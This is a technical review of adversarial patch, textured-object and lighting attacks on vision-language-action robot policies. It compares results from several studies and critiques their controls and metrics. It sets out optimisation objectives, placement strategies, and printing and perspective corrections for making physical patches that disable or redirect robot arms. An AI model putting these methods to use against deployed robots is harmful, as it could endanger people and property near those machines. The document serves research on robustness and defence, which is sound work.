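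To take over the robot, the attacker needs far more control than a printed patch would require. The patches cover 25% of the image, and the attacker has to insert them into the live camera feed, even when attacking a real robot. Yin and colleagues did not test a printed version or a VLA policy.

### What each result counts as success

The headline figures for these attacks measure different achievements:

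| Measure | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Failure rate (Han and colleagues) | The robot doesn't finish the user's task |
| Match with the chosen action (Han and colleagues) | A single step matches the attacker's action |
| Disrupted reasoning (Huang and colleagues) | The attack disrupts the plan in at least one step |
| Attack success (Huang and colleagues; Ye and colleagues) | The robot completes the attacker's task |
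| Directional success (Yin and colleagues) | The average movement shifts in the intended direction |
| Takeover success (Yin and colleagues) | The robot reaches the attacker's target with a person steering |

A robot can also head for the attacker's object without completing the attacker's task. On InstructVLA, the arm's path scored −0.33 with random noise, clearly closer to the user's task. The reasoning-only patch raised the score to −0.03, about halfway between the two tasks, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 4% of trials.

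DURA's 100% and TRAP's 34% on InstructVLA are therefore weak evidence of which patch is more dangerous. Huang and colleagues don't report how often the user's task failed, and an attack counts as failed if the robot drops the carrot without reaching the knife.

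## How patch size, position and time in view change the effect

An attacker must choose a patch's size and position as well as its pattern. The robot's movements partly determine how long the cameras see the patch. These conditions can matter as much as the pattern. One patch made a policy fail every episode when placed in the image corner it was optimised for, but the policy still succeeded in about 95% of episodes when the patch was in either of two other corners.

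### Size

Papers give patch sizes either in pixels or as a share of the image. For the usual image of 224 × 224 pixels, they convert as follows:

| Patch in pixels | Share of the image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 2.0% | DRIFT against $\pi_0$ |
| 42 × 42 | 3.5% | The partial-observation attack described below |
| 50 × 50 | 5.0% | EDPA in the removal experiment described below |
| 64 × 64 | 8.2% | DRIFT against $\pi_{0.5}$ |
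| 81 × 81 | 13.1% | TAPDreamer against FastWAM |

Han and colleagues varied the size of DURA's natural-looking patches. They attacked OpenVLA on the Spatial suite with full access to the model, and averaged results over three random seeds for each size. The failure rate stayed modest for patches of up to 1% of the image, then rose to 77% at 2%, 99% at 5% and 100% at every larger size. OpenVLA fails 15.3% of Spatial episodes with no patch and 27% with an ordinary picture in view.

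Lu, Jiang and colleagues found an even sharper jump for TAPDreamer, their attack on the encoder of world action models. FastWAM's success rate was 65.6% with a patch that covered 3.35% of the input, but only 3.85% with a patch about five pixels wider, which covered 3.96%. These percentages aren't directly comparable to DURA's, because FastWAM's input consists of the main and wrist images side by side, and the patch appears only in the main one. The two patches covered 6.7% and 7.9% of the main image.

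The closed loop may explain why the effect appears so suddenly. A robot can correct small errors, so a weak patch causes few failures, but most episodes fail once the errors exceed what it can correct. The results also depend on chance in the optimisation. Han and colleagues' results varied most between seeds when the patch covered 2% to 3% of the image, and did not vary once the patch was large enough to make every episode fail. Near the threshold, some runs apparently find a strong enough pattern and others don't. If Lu, Jiang and colleagues optimised only one patch for each size, their curve may look steeper than an average over several patches would.

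The minimum size of an effective patch varies with the attack and the victim policy. DURA's patches exploited the whole policy, while TAPDreamer's exploited only a public encoder. OpenVLA also depends on a single image, whereas FastWAM still received a clean wrist image. The victim matters even when the attack stays the same. DRIFT disabled $\pi_0$ with a patch covering 2% of the wrist image, but Tae and Lee used four times that area against $\pi_{0.5}$.

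Covering more of the view can't explain the jump, because FastWAM's success rate with a random patch fell only from 90.8% to 89.25% over the same small increase in size. With a random patch at TAPDreamer's full size, it was 81.45%. The loss from covering the view therefore grows gradually, and the threshold comes from the optimised pattern.

A larger object in the scene isn't always more effective. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, put an optimised texture on a ball and placed it in the workspace of a simulated two-armed robot. A ball with a radius of 3 cm did the most harm. Smaller balls filled too few pixels, and a 5 cm ball often extended past the edge of the camera image as the arms moved. However, their main texture was designed for a 3 cm ball, so if they only resized it for this test, it would tend to work best at that size anyway.

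### Patches made for one position or for many

TAPDreamer's patch always occupies the same pixels during optimisation. To test how much this matters, Lu, Jiang and colleagues copied the finished patch from the upper-left corner of the main image to the other three corners. They also optimised a new patch for each corner. The table gives FastWAM's success rates.

| Corner | Random patch | Patch optimised for this corner | Patch copied from upper left |
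|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 81.45% | 0% | 0% |
| Upper right | 97.55% | 0% | 93.50% |
| Lower left | 96.20% | 0% | 94.85% |
| Lower right | 93.80% | 0% | 95.00% |

An attacker can apparently disable FastWAM from any corner, but needs a different pattern for each. A patch copied from one corner to another did almost no more harm than random pixels, and in the lower right it did slightly less. A control patch also has to be in the same place as the attack, because random pixels lowered FastWAM's success rate by 16 percentage points in the upper-left corner and by almost nothing in the upper-right.

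It is unclear how far a patch has to move before it stops working. The encoder's attention layer divides the image into cells of 16 × 16 pixels, and the copied patches moved by 143 pixels, one pixel less than nine whole cells. This changed their alignment with the grid slightly, as well as their position in the scene. Lu, Jiang and colleagues did not test small shifts, which would separate the effects of these two changes. If a one-pixel shift is enough to stop a patch working, nobody could place a printed version accurately enough for it to work.

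Attackers can avoid this dependence by varying the patch's position during optimisation. UPA-RFAS, the transferable attack of Lu and colleagues, draws a new position, skew and rotation for the patch at every update. In testing, the patch's position was fixed for each suite and chosen to avoid covering objects. The patch cut the success rate of one version of OpenVLA-OFT to 5.75%, so an attacker doesn't have to optimise for an exact position to get a strong effect. A patch optimised this way is presumably weaker in any one spot than a patch optimised for that spot, but UPA-RFAS and TAPDreamer differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show how much.

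### A patch under the object

Both of these attacks paste the patch into the image. The Object-Associated Patch Attack (OAPA), from *One Patch, Many Policies* (November 2026), instead places it in the simulated scene, as a 25 cm square sheet under one of the objects the robot has to handle, leaving the object visible. The sheet stays fixed on the table, so its position and shape in the wrist camera's view change as the hand moves.

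The attacker optimises one pattern using the ten tasks of the Long suite and full access to FastWAM. In each task, the sheet lies under the first movable object that the instruction mentions. Each of the 8,000 updates uses one recorded moment from every task. The attack calculates where the corners of the sheet would appear in each camera's image, then draws the sheet only where nothing stands in front of it:

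$$M_v(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } z_{\text{sheet}}(x) \le z_{\text{scene}}(x) + \epsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $M_v(x)$ is 1 if pixel $x$ of camera $v$ shows the sheet. The two values of $z$ are the depths of the sheet and of the original scene at that pixel, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The attack also varies the sheet's rotation, brightness and contrast in the same way for both cameras.

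The objective acts near the end of the network. FastWAM plans 32 actions at a time, and the attack targets the 32 feature vectors from which it reads them. If $h$ stands for all of these features with clean images and $h_p$ for the same features with the sheet in view, the attacker maximises one of two distances:

$$D_R = \frac{\|h_p - h\|}{\|h\|} \qquad\qquad D_C = 1 - \cos(h_p, h)$$

$D_R$ grows when the features change in size or direction, while $D_C$ depends only on direction. If a patch doubled every feature, $D_R$ would be 1 and $D_C$ would be 0. Neither distance specifies a wrong action, so one pattern can be used for tasks that require different movements. The two versions performed similarly in the experiments.

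The next table shows success rates for the version that uses $D_C$, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models. The attacker had access only to FastWAM, so the results for the other four policies show how well the attack transfers.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch under object | OAPA under object | OAPA, lower left of table | OAPA, centre | OAPA, lower right |
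|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.25% | 32.5% | 73.25% | 78.25% | 85.75% |
| LaWAM | 99% | 92.25% | 36.75% | 82.5% | 81.25% | 91% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86% | 38.75% | 82.25% | 74.75% | 90.75% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25% | 87.5% | 50% | 87% | 78% | 85.5% |
| $\pi_0$ | 93% | 76.25% | 26% | 77% | 50.5% | 82.5% |

Success was 24.5 to 44.5 percentage points lower with the patch under the object than at the most harmful of the other three spots. The paper treats this as evidence that the area around a task object is the best place to attack, but the patch was optimised only for positions under objects, and TAPDreamer shows how badly a patch can do in a place it was not made for. Testing the claim would require optimising new patches for the other spots on the table.

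Results with the random patch give some independent support for the paper's view. Under the object, random pixels lowered FastWAM's success rate to 62.25%, a larger drop than the optimised pattern caused anywhere else on the table. The object lies on top of the patch, so the patch can't have hidden it. A busy background may make the object harder to pick out, and the patch also comes close to the wrist camera as the hand moves in to grasp. On the other four policies, the random patch lowered the success rate by 7 to 17 points, and the optimised pattern lowered it by another 37 to 56.

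These averages combine very different results across suites. With the patch under the object, Cosmos Policy completed 7% of Object episodes but 74% of Spatial episodes. OpenVLA-OFT completed 80% of Spatial episodes with the adversarial patch and 88% with a random patch, so the adversarial pattern itself added little in that case.

The paper also re-optimised four other attacks on FastWAM with the sheet under the object. DRIFT came closest to OAPA, leaving the policies it had to transfer to with average success rates of 35% to 56%. Under TAPDreamer, FastWAM's success rate was 41.5%, compared with 0% when the patch was pasted at fixed pixels. This suggests that digitally pasted patches are effective partly because they never move in the image.

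### Choosing which object the robot mishandles

An attacker can also use the patch's position to choose a target. Six tasks in the Long suite require the robot to move two objects. For these, *One Patch, Many Policies* moved the patch from under the first object to under the second without changing its pattern. Over five policies and 300 episodes, the robots completed the task in 7 episodes with the $D_C$ version and 10 with the $D_R$ version.

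The robots handled the first object correctly in 265 of the 293 failed episodes with the $D_C$ version and 253 of 290 with the $D_R$ version. In the videos, most failures occurred while the robot was handling the second object. This pattern was weakest on $\pi_0$, which handled the first object correctly in 63% to 69% of its failed episodes.

This is good evidence that the patch does little harm until the robot turns to the object above it, but weaker evidence that an attacker can target whichever object they choose. A robot that normally starts with the first object will often have finished with it before any later failure, whatever the cause. It would be more convincing if the robot still handled the second object correctly with the patch under the first, but the paper does not report this. A robot that gets stuck on the first object may never reach the second, in which case the attacker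 would have stopped it from handling both.

### Letting the policy's attention choose the position

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* uses the policy's attention maps to choose where to place the patch. The attacker sees only the first $K$ frames of an episode, 40 by default, while test episodes could last 220 to 520 steps. The patch appears in the frame after those $K$ and stays at the same place in the image until the episode ends.

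To find that place, the attacker takes the last frame seen and records how strongly each word of the instruction attends to each tile of the image. Every tile receives the highest value that any word gives it:

$$S[i,j] = \max_{z} A_z[i,j]$$

where $A_z[i,j]$ is the attention from word piece $z$ to the tile in row $i$ and column $j$. The attacker then slides a window of 3 × 3 tiles across this map and puts the patch where the sum of $S$ is highest. Using the last frame worked slightly better than averaging the attention over all the frames. With 30 frames, 81.0% of episodes failed with the first method and 77.7% with the second.

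The pattern has two goals. One is to shift the policy's attention away from the objects named in the instruction. For each noun, the attack calculates the centre of its attention with and without the patch, and rewards the squared distance between them. The other goal is to make the arm turn sharply. The attacker takes the path of the robot's hand so far, extends it in 100 random directions, and fits a smooth curve $\mathbf{r}(t)$ through each result. The sharpness of a bend is its curvature,

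$$\kappa(t) = \frac{\|\mathbf{r}'(t) \times \mathbf{r}''(t)\|}{\|\mathbf{r}'(t)\|^3}$$

The attack picks the direction that increases curvature most and optimises the patch to turn the robot's movements in that direction. With 30 frames, removing the attention goal reduced the failure rate from 81% to 64%, and removing the curvature goal instead reduced it to 67%.

The table compares average failure rates on OpenVLA for different numbers of observed frames. Wang and colleagues' three action-based attacks (UADA, UPA and TMA) used the same frames and the same 50 iterations.

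| Frames observed | UADA | UPA | TMA | Partial-observation attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 34% | 33% | 59% |
| 20 | 42% | 43% | 43% | 73% |
| 30 | 59% | 56% | 55% | 81% |
| 40 | 56% | 55% | 55% | 81% |

Observing more than 30 frames did not improve the attack further. A longer observation gives the attacker more information but, according to the paper, leaves less of the episode to attack on short tasks.

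These failure rates are hard to compare with those in other studies. With 10 frames, UADA made OpenVLA fail only 12% of Long episodes, but Wang and colleagues measured a 46.3% failure rate on that suite with no patch. The two studies must differ in which episodes they count or how they run the policy.

In the paper's test of its placement rule on the ten Goal tasks, attention-guided patches caused more failures than randomly placed ones. The attention-guided patches may cause some of these failures simply by hiding objects the robot needs, since the tiles with the most attention tend to show those objects. Wang and colleagues deliberately avoided covering such objects. Placing a random pattern at the attention-guided position would separate the effect of hiding objects from the effect of the adversarial pattern, but the paper has no such control.

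### Which cameras see the attack

Many robots have cameras both above the table and on the wrist, so one camera may have a clean view when another does not. Yang and colleagues measured how much this helps by making the textured ball appear in only some of the camera views. Their simulated robot had one overhead camera and a camera on each wrist. They tested two policies, $\pi_0$ and RDT, which also produces actions by refining noise. The figures are percentage points of success lost over 13 tasks in uncluttered scenes.

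| Cameras that see the ball | RDT | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 32.3 | 39.9 |
| Two | 26.1 | 31.2 |
| One | 15.8 | 18.6 |
| Overhead camera only | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Wrist cameras only | 17.9 | 21.3 |

In cluttered scenes, the order was the same, but both policies succeeded so rarely without the ball that adding it could not lower their success rates by much.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the wrist cameras are more vulnerable because they supply more of the information needed for the task. The comparison isn't quite fair, since there are two wrist cameras and only one overhead, but judging by their other figures, the conclusion still seems to hold. If the "one camera" row averages evenly over the three cameras, corrupting a single wrist camera causes a loss of about 17.5 points on RDT and 20.5 on $\pi_0$, almost as much as corrupting both. By the same reasoning, corrupting one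 wrist camera and the overhead camera causes a loss of about 30 points on RDT, close to the loss with all three. The ball seems to do most harm when it corrupts both wrist and overhead views.

These losses come from the whole ball, not only its texture. Yang and colleagues report no test with a plain ball, which would also be an unfamiliar object in the scene and cover more of the robot's view when more cameras saw it.

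A second camera limits the damage from a moderately effective attack, but it doesn't protect against a strong one. DRIFT made $\pi_0$ fail with a patch in the wrist view alone, and TAPDreamer made FastWAM fail with a patch in the main view alone. In both cases, the policy had a clean image from another camera but could not use it.

### What remains after the patch is gone

A patch may disappear from the camera image because a person picks it up, the arm blocks it, or a defence removes it. Longer exposure generally does more harm, as Horiba and colleagues found with UADA patches on $\pi_{0.5}$. But some of the harm can continue after the patch is gone.

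Wu and colleagues measured this in their removal experiment, with EDPA patches on OpenVLA-OFT. They restarted each run from a saved state of the simulation, but the simulator's save function left out some values, such as the gripper controller's current command. Restarted runs drifted away from the originals until the team added the missing values.

They counted exposure from when the patch began to work, which could be well after it came into view. That starting point was the first of two consecutive checks at which the patch changed the robot's actions by more than a random patch does 95% of the time. The median starting point on the Long suite was step 58, almost three seconds into the episode. On Goal, it was step 10, when they made their first check.

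The table shows how often the robot went on to finish the task. The two middle columns are controls, with artificial errors of the same size and no patch.

| Suite and exposure | EDPA patch | Errors in one direction | Errors in random directions | Random patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 0 s | 77.9% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 94.8% |
| Long, 0.4 s | 70.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 93.3% |
| Long, 0.8 s | 64.9% | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |
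| Long, 2 s | 36.2% | 87.0% | 89.9% | 95.7% |
| Goal, 0 s | 96.8% | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Goal, 0.4 s | 93.5% | 96.7% | 94.6% | 97.8% |
| Goal, 0.8 s | 75.0% | 92.4% | 95.7% | 96.7% |
| Goal, 2 s | 39.3% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 93.3% |

The robot finished all of these episodes when there was no patch and no added errors. After two seconds on Long, the gap between the patch and errors in one direction was 50.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 37.7 to 62.3). The gap was positive on all ten Long tasks and nine of the ten Goal tasks, so a few unusual tasks can't explain it. The original OpenVLA showed a similar pattern. At the start of the effect, its recovery rate was 26.5 points lower after an EDPA patch than after a random one, and two seconds later it was 39.4 points lower.

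Once a patch is removed, its effect on the policy's commands seems to end almost at once, but the arm and objects remain where those commands left them. While TAPDreamer's patch was in view, FastWAM lifted less, aimed too low and tended to open its gripper. When Lu, Jiang and colleagues removed the patch, the gripper commands shifted back towards closing in the next plan. Some tasks then succeeded even after 20 corrupted plans because the robot could correct its position, though it could not always make up for a dropped object or a missed chance to grasp. A patch that only freezes the arm should leave less to undo, and the real robot in Han and colleagues' test resumed its task when they took the patch away.

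This doesn't explain why EDPA's errors are so much harder to recover from than artificial errors of the same size. Wu and colleagues first suspected that the cause was the errors' consistent direction. On Long, errors at neighbouring checks pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.37 for a random patch. But the robot usually recovered from errors that were even more consistent and always pointed in one direction. Collisions don't fully explain the difference either. On Long, the robot touched the scene for an average of 8.9 steps with the EDPA patch and 3.9 with a random one, but on Goal there was hardly any contact and recovery was almost as poor.

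The patch may concentrate its errors in the components of the action that matter most. Wu and colleagues matched the average error over all components, so a large error in the gripper or in height would count the same as small errors spread over every component, even though the small errors would usually do less harm. Matching the errors separately for each component would test this. Some robots may also have failed only because they were delayed, and a longer time limit would show how many.

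## Printed patches and textured objects on real robots

The printer, the room's lighting, the camera lens and the sensor each change a patch's pattern before it reaches the policy. Wang and colleagues measured a failure rate of 43% on a real UR10e arm, compared with up to 100% in simulation. Other groups found a much smaller gap, but some of them tested the attack under easier conditions.

### From pixels to paper

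A camera rarely faces a sheet of paper squarely. Wang and colleagues prepared for this by distorting the patch at random during optimisation. A point $(x, y)$ on the patch moves to

$$\begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & s_y \\ s_x & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \end{bmatrix}$$

where $\theta$ is a random rotation and $s_x$ and $s_y$ are random shears. Wang and colleagues give the limits as 30 and 0.2, presumably 30 degrees of rotation and a shear of 0.2 in either direction.

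Shear turns a square into a parallelogram, whose opposite edges are still equal in length. Perspective does not preserve this. If the near edge of a sheet is 60 cm from the camera and the far edge is 80 cm away, the far edge looks only three-quarters as long. No combination of shear and rotation produces that shape, but a homography does:

$$x' = \frac{ax + by + c}{gx + hy + 1}, \qquad y' = \frac{dx + ey + f}{gx + hy + 1}$$

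The denominator makes distant parts of the sheet appear smaller. If $g$ and $h$ are zero, opposite edges stay parallel, as with shear. Each corner of the sheet gives two equations, so an attacker who can predict where the four corners will appear in the image can solve for all eight constants. *One Patch, Many Policies* does this for OAPA, its attack that places a sheet under a task object. One homography is enough for a fixed camera, but a wrist camera needs a new one after every movement.

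Blur is harder to predict because it depends on focus, distance and the speed of the arm. OAPA's 25 cm sheet consists of 50 × 50 coloured squares, each 5 mm wide. If the sheet is only 25 pixels wide in the camera image, four squares merge into one pixel and the policy receives only their average colour. Yang and colleagues, who textured a ball instead of a sheet, therefore penalised differences between neighbouring pixels:

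$$\text{roughness} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \sqrt{d_x^2 + d_y^2}$$

where $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the differences in colour between a pixel and its neighbours to the side and below. They expected smoother textures to survive printing errors better. Removing this penalty, together with a limit on pixel brightness, changed the simulated results by less than one percentage point. They printed only the smoothed version, so its benefit on a real robot is untested.

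Colours change too, because a printer can't reproduce every colour on a screen and the camera then applies its own colour settings. An attacker can correct for this by printing a chart of known colours, photographing it with a similar camera, and fitting a function from the intended colours to the recorded ones. Applying that function during optimisation suits the patch to the colours the camera will record. Huang and colleagues corrected TRAP's printed patches for colour, but OAPA and the textured ball rely on random changes of brightness and contrast. These changes account for images that are too dark or too pale, but not for a printer that alters specific colours, for example by turning one shade of green into brown.

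The arm may also pass in front of a real patch. OAPA's optimisation accounts for this, but most digital attacks paste the patch on top of everything in the image.

Finally, the robot may not carry out the policy's commands exactly. Lu and colleagues suggest that mechanical redundancy and smoothing of the arm's path partly compensate for wrong decisions on a real robot. They also point to clutter, noise, motion blur and stronger perspective in real images. But they compared patches optimised on simulated recordings with patches optimised on real ones, and tested both in simulation, so only the visual differences can explain the gap they measured. If smoothing does help, it should help most against jerky errors, because averaging successive commands cancels jitter but not a steady push in one direction.

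### Flat patches on real arms

Wang and colleagues used a UR10e with a two-finger gripper and one fixed webcam. They ran 100 trials with a UADA patch and report no further adaptation for the real robot. They count three tasks in the paper but list four in its supplement: putting a carrot on a plate, putting corn on a plate, putting a carrot in a bowl, and turning a pot upright.

They counted only tasks that the policy completed without the patch. This excludes tasks the robot could never do, but a task that succeeded once may still fail the next time without a patch, because real trials are never identical. If the policy normally succeeded 80% of the time, for example, about a fifth of the repeats would fail anyway. Repeating the tasks with a random patch would show how much of the 43% to subtract.

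The attack in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* did far more damage. OpenVLA controlled a ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro arm using one overhead camera, with an 18 × 18 cm printed patch in the workspace. Each task had 50 trials with the patch and 50 without:

| Task | Success without patch | Success with patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put the ranch bottle into the pot | 72% | 12% |
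| Move the tiger from the red bowl to the gray bowl | 58% | 8% |

These drops are too large to be due to chance. The failure rates of 88% and 92% are higher than the attack's 81% average in simulation, although the tasks are different. One likely reason is that the patch stood on a rigid support and roughly faced the camera, which removed most of the perspective distortion. However, the support also added a new upright object to the workspace, and there were no trials with a random pattern on it. The results therefore show that this printed object disrupts OpenVLA, but not how much of the disruption comes from the adversarial pattern.

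This attack uses the opening frames of a task to optimise a patch. Optimisation took about 50 seconds on an H100 processor. At six actions a second, OpenVLA would reach the 220-step limit of a LIBERO-Spatial episode in 37 seconds, before the patch was ready to print. The attack therefore suits a robot that repeats the same task, because the attacker can observe one run and disrupt a later one.

Lu and colleagues tested UPA-RFAS on a real robot without access to the victim policy. They ran three tasks (grasping, placing and manipulating objects) three times each, with the patch in different positions, and the robot failed every time. They treat these trials as qualitative and give no success rate without the patch. Nine failures in a row suggest that the patch has a strong effect, but nine trials are too few to estimate it precisely. A setup that failed 75% of the time would fail all nine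 trials about once in 13 attempts.

*One Patch, Many Policies* reports that printed versions of both OAPA patches also disrupted a real robot. The paper gives the robot, tasks and number of trials only in a supplement, so its claim can't be compared with the others. Printed TRAP and TRACO patches, which have to make the robot do a chosen task, succeeded in between a third and just over half of trials.

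### A textured ball on an ALOHA robot

Yang and colleagues moved from simulation to a real ALOHA, a two-armed robot. They 3D-printed a 3 cm-radius ball, applied the texture they had optimised in simulation, and tested it on five tasks, such as picking up two bottles or pressing a stapler. Optimising the texture required only the policies' outputs but took about a week on an A100 processor.

They report that the drop in success on the real robot, in percentage points, was 81.4% of the drop in uncluttered simulated scenes for RDT and 82.2% for $\pi_0$. The table shows averages for the same five tasks.

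| | RDT, simulated | RDT, real | $\pi_0$, simulated | $\pi_0$, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the ball | 58.0% | 43.2% | 75.8% | 60.2% |
| Success with the ball | 26.6% | 17.6% | 37.2% | 28.4% |
| Percentage points lost | 31.4 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 31.8 |
| Share of successes lost | 54% | 59% | 51% | 53% |

Even without the ball, the real robots succeeded less often than the simulated ones, so they had fewer successes to lose. The ball cut their success rate by a slightly larger proportion than it did in simulation.

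The close agreement among these numbers is a reason for caution. The surviving share of the effect was between 79% and 84% for all ten combinations of task and policy, but even with 100 real trials per condition, chance alone would typically shift each share by 13 to 26 percentage points. Yang and colleagues do not state how many real trials they ran, so the agreement is hard to explain. As in the simulated tests, they had no plain ball for comparison.

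### Why a flat patch depends on the viewpoint

The area that a flat patch fills in an image is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\cos\phi}{r^2}$$

where $r$ is the distance from the camera and $\phi$ is the angle between the line of sight and a line perpendicular to the patch. At 60 degrees, the patch looks half as large as it does face-on, and at 80 degrees about a sixth as large. A ball fills about the same area from every side.

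*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured what this does to an attack. The target was a small network, rather than a VLA policy, that had learned to move a gripper towards a soup can using only a wrist camera. The researchers optimised a texture for a mustard bottle and, for comparison, a flat pattern for the top of a thin box, using the same renderer and objective. The table shows how often the gripper failed to reach the can and how often it went to the adversarial object instead.

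| Viewing angle | Flat patch: failed | Flat patch: redirected | 3D object: failed | 3D object: redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 77.0% | 73.0% | 79.0% | 78.0% |
| 20–30° | 66.8% | 54.8% | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| 40–50° | 56.6% | 31.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
| 60–70° | 48.8% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| 70–90° | 44.2% | 10.6% | 56.6% | 34.2% |

The flat patch and the 3D object were almost equally effective when seen face-on, but the patch weakened much faster as the viewing angle grew. The 3D object also became less effective at large angles, even though its visible area changes less, so the loss of visible area is probably not the only reason the attacks weaken.

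A moving camera creates a second problem for the attacker, because the object can leave the view altogether. Lee and colleagues therefore optimised the texture to attract the gripper:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pose}} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{v}_{\text{grip}}, \mathbf{v}_{\text{obj}}) + 0.1\,\|\mathbf{p}_{\text{obj}} - \mathbf{p}_{\text{next}}\|$$

The cosine compares the direction the gripper would point after its next movement with the direction to the adversarial object. The last term is the distance that would remain between them. A gripper that approaches the object also keeps it in front of the camera. In simulation, the full attack made 82% of episodes fail. A texture optimised only to change the policy's actions and draw attention away from the can made 15% fail, because the policy recovered once the object was out of view.

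The texture also has to work as the camera gets closer. From far away, the camera resolves only broad shapes, while close up it also picks up fine detail. Lee and colleagues started the optimisation with distant views and gradually moved to near ones. This gave a failure rate of 82%, compared with 75% when they mixed all distances from the start.

They then tested printed objects on a Fetch robot with a wrist camera, running 30 trials for each combination of setting and object shape. The target was a soup can in the first setting and a cube in the second.

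| Setting and object | Failed, simulated | Failed, real | Redirected, simulated | Redirected, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, cube | 80.6% | 73.3% | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| First, cylinder | 84.6% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| Second, cube | 83.0% | 60.0% | 72.8% | 50.0% |
| Second, cylinder | 85.4% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 53.3% |

Across all 120 real trials, the robot failed to reach its target in 68% and went to the adversarial object in 59%. The simulated averages were 83% and 74%, about 15 percentage points higher on each measure. When other objects hid 40% to 70% of the adversarial object, the real failure rate was still 57% in the first setting and 50% in the second.

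Lee and colleagues report no trials with a plain cube or cylinder. The redirection rate partly makes up for this, since a robot that missed its target would not be especially likely to end up at the adversarial object. The task also required little precision, as the gripper only had to come within 10 cm of an object and didn't have to grasp anything.

### Texturing the object that the robot handles

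*Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) puts the adversarial pattern on the object that the robot has to pick up. The pattern stays on the object's surface as the object turns or the viewing angle changes, and the robot can't do its task without looking at the object.

The difficulty is that LIBERO's simulator draws the scene in a way that gives no gradient for an object's colours. Tex3D therefore draws each frame twice. The ordinary simulator draws the whole scene, and a second renderer, which does provide gradients, draws only the target object with matching position, camera and lighting. The attack combines the two images:

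$$O_t = m_t \odot x_t^{\text{object}} + (1 - m_t) \odot x_t^{\text{scene}}$$

where $m_t$ is 1 on the object's pixels and 0 elsewhere. This resembles the formula for pasting a patch, but the mask now follows the object's outline in each frame. The optimisation then changes the object's colours to push the policy's action away from the one it would choose with the ordinary object. It gives extra weight to moments when the image changes quickly, such as the start of a grasp. This raised OpenVLA's average failure rate to 88.1%, compared with 82.1% when every frame counted equally.

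The table gives average failure rates on the four LIBERO suites, all in simulation.

| Policy | Ordinary object | Random texture | Texture optimised on this policy | Texture optimised on OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% | 66.7% |
| $\pi_0$ | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% | 39.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% | 32.1% |

The random textures did little harm, so an unfamiliar surface alone does not explain these failures. Plain red, green, blue or yellow objects also caused few additional failures on OpenVLA or OpenVLA-OFT. The adversarial texture transferred to $\pi_0$, whereas Lu and colleagues' flat patch, also optimised on OpenVLA, had little effect on that policy. A texture on the target may transfer better because any policy has to find the object before grasping it. However, the attacker needs more access, since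 they must alter or replace the object itself.

The physical tests used a Franka Panda arm with a single camera. Chen and colleagues 3D-printed ordinary and adversarial versions of the objects and ran 100 trials per task, with the objects or patches at different offsets from their intended positions. The failure rates were:

- 66.8% to 67.6% with Tex3D
- 40.8% to 50.8% with flat patches made by Wang and colleagues' method
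- 49.8% to 56.6% with flat patches that also had random transformations during optimisation

Random transformations therefore made the flat patches more effective, but still less effective than the textured objects. All three ranges include failures that would have happened with ordinary objects. This matters little for comparing the attacks, but the texture may not have caused all of the failures in the first range.

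### How much the attackers knew

Most of these attackers knew a lot about the scene in advance. Tex3D requires a 3D model of the target object, and its developers printed that object themselves. Yang and colleagues optimised their texture on simulated versions of the same tasks, for the same type of robot. The partial-observation attack uses images from the start of the task. Wang and colleagues, who did not adapt their patch to the real robot, measured the lowest failure rate of these attacks. This fits the idea that knowing the scene helps, but the experiments also differ in their robots, policies and ways of counting failures.

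The tasks were also short, and usually involved reaching for, moving or turning one or two objects. Longer tasks would give errors more time to build up, but they would also give the arm more chances to block the patch and the policy more chances to recover, so it is hard to say whether failure rates would rise or fall.

The UR10e, ROKAE, ALOHA, Fetch and Panda trials each used only one type of robot. A more informative test would try the same printed patch on several types of robot, in rooms the attacker had never seen, and alternate it with a random print of the same size.

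## Projected light and changes in lighting

A camera sees a printed patch by reflected light, so a change in lighting can alter how both the patch and its surroundings look. There is good evidence on whether ordinary changes in lighting make a policy fail and whether an attacker can use light itself as the attack, but almost none on whether a printed patch still works when the lighting changes.

### Ordinary changes in lighting

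*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on LIBERO tasks altered in seven ways. For lighting, it varied the light's colour and direction, the strength of highlights on shiny surfaces, and whether objects cast shadows. The table shows success rates for eight of the policies.

| Policy | No change | Light | Camera viewpoint | Robot's starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 4.1% |
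| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 85.8% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, main camera only | 95.3% | 68.2% | 16.8% | 43.7% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 79.6% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 85.5% | 73.0% | 66.4% | 24.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 59.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |
| NORA | 87.9% | 31.0% | 4.0% | 41.1% |
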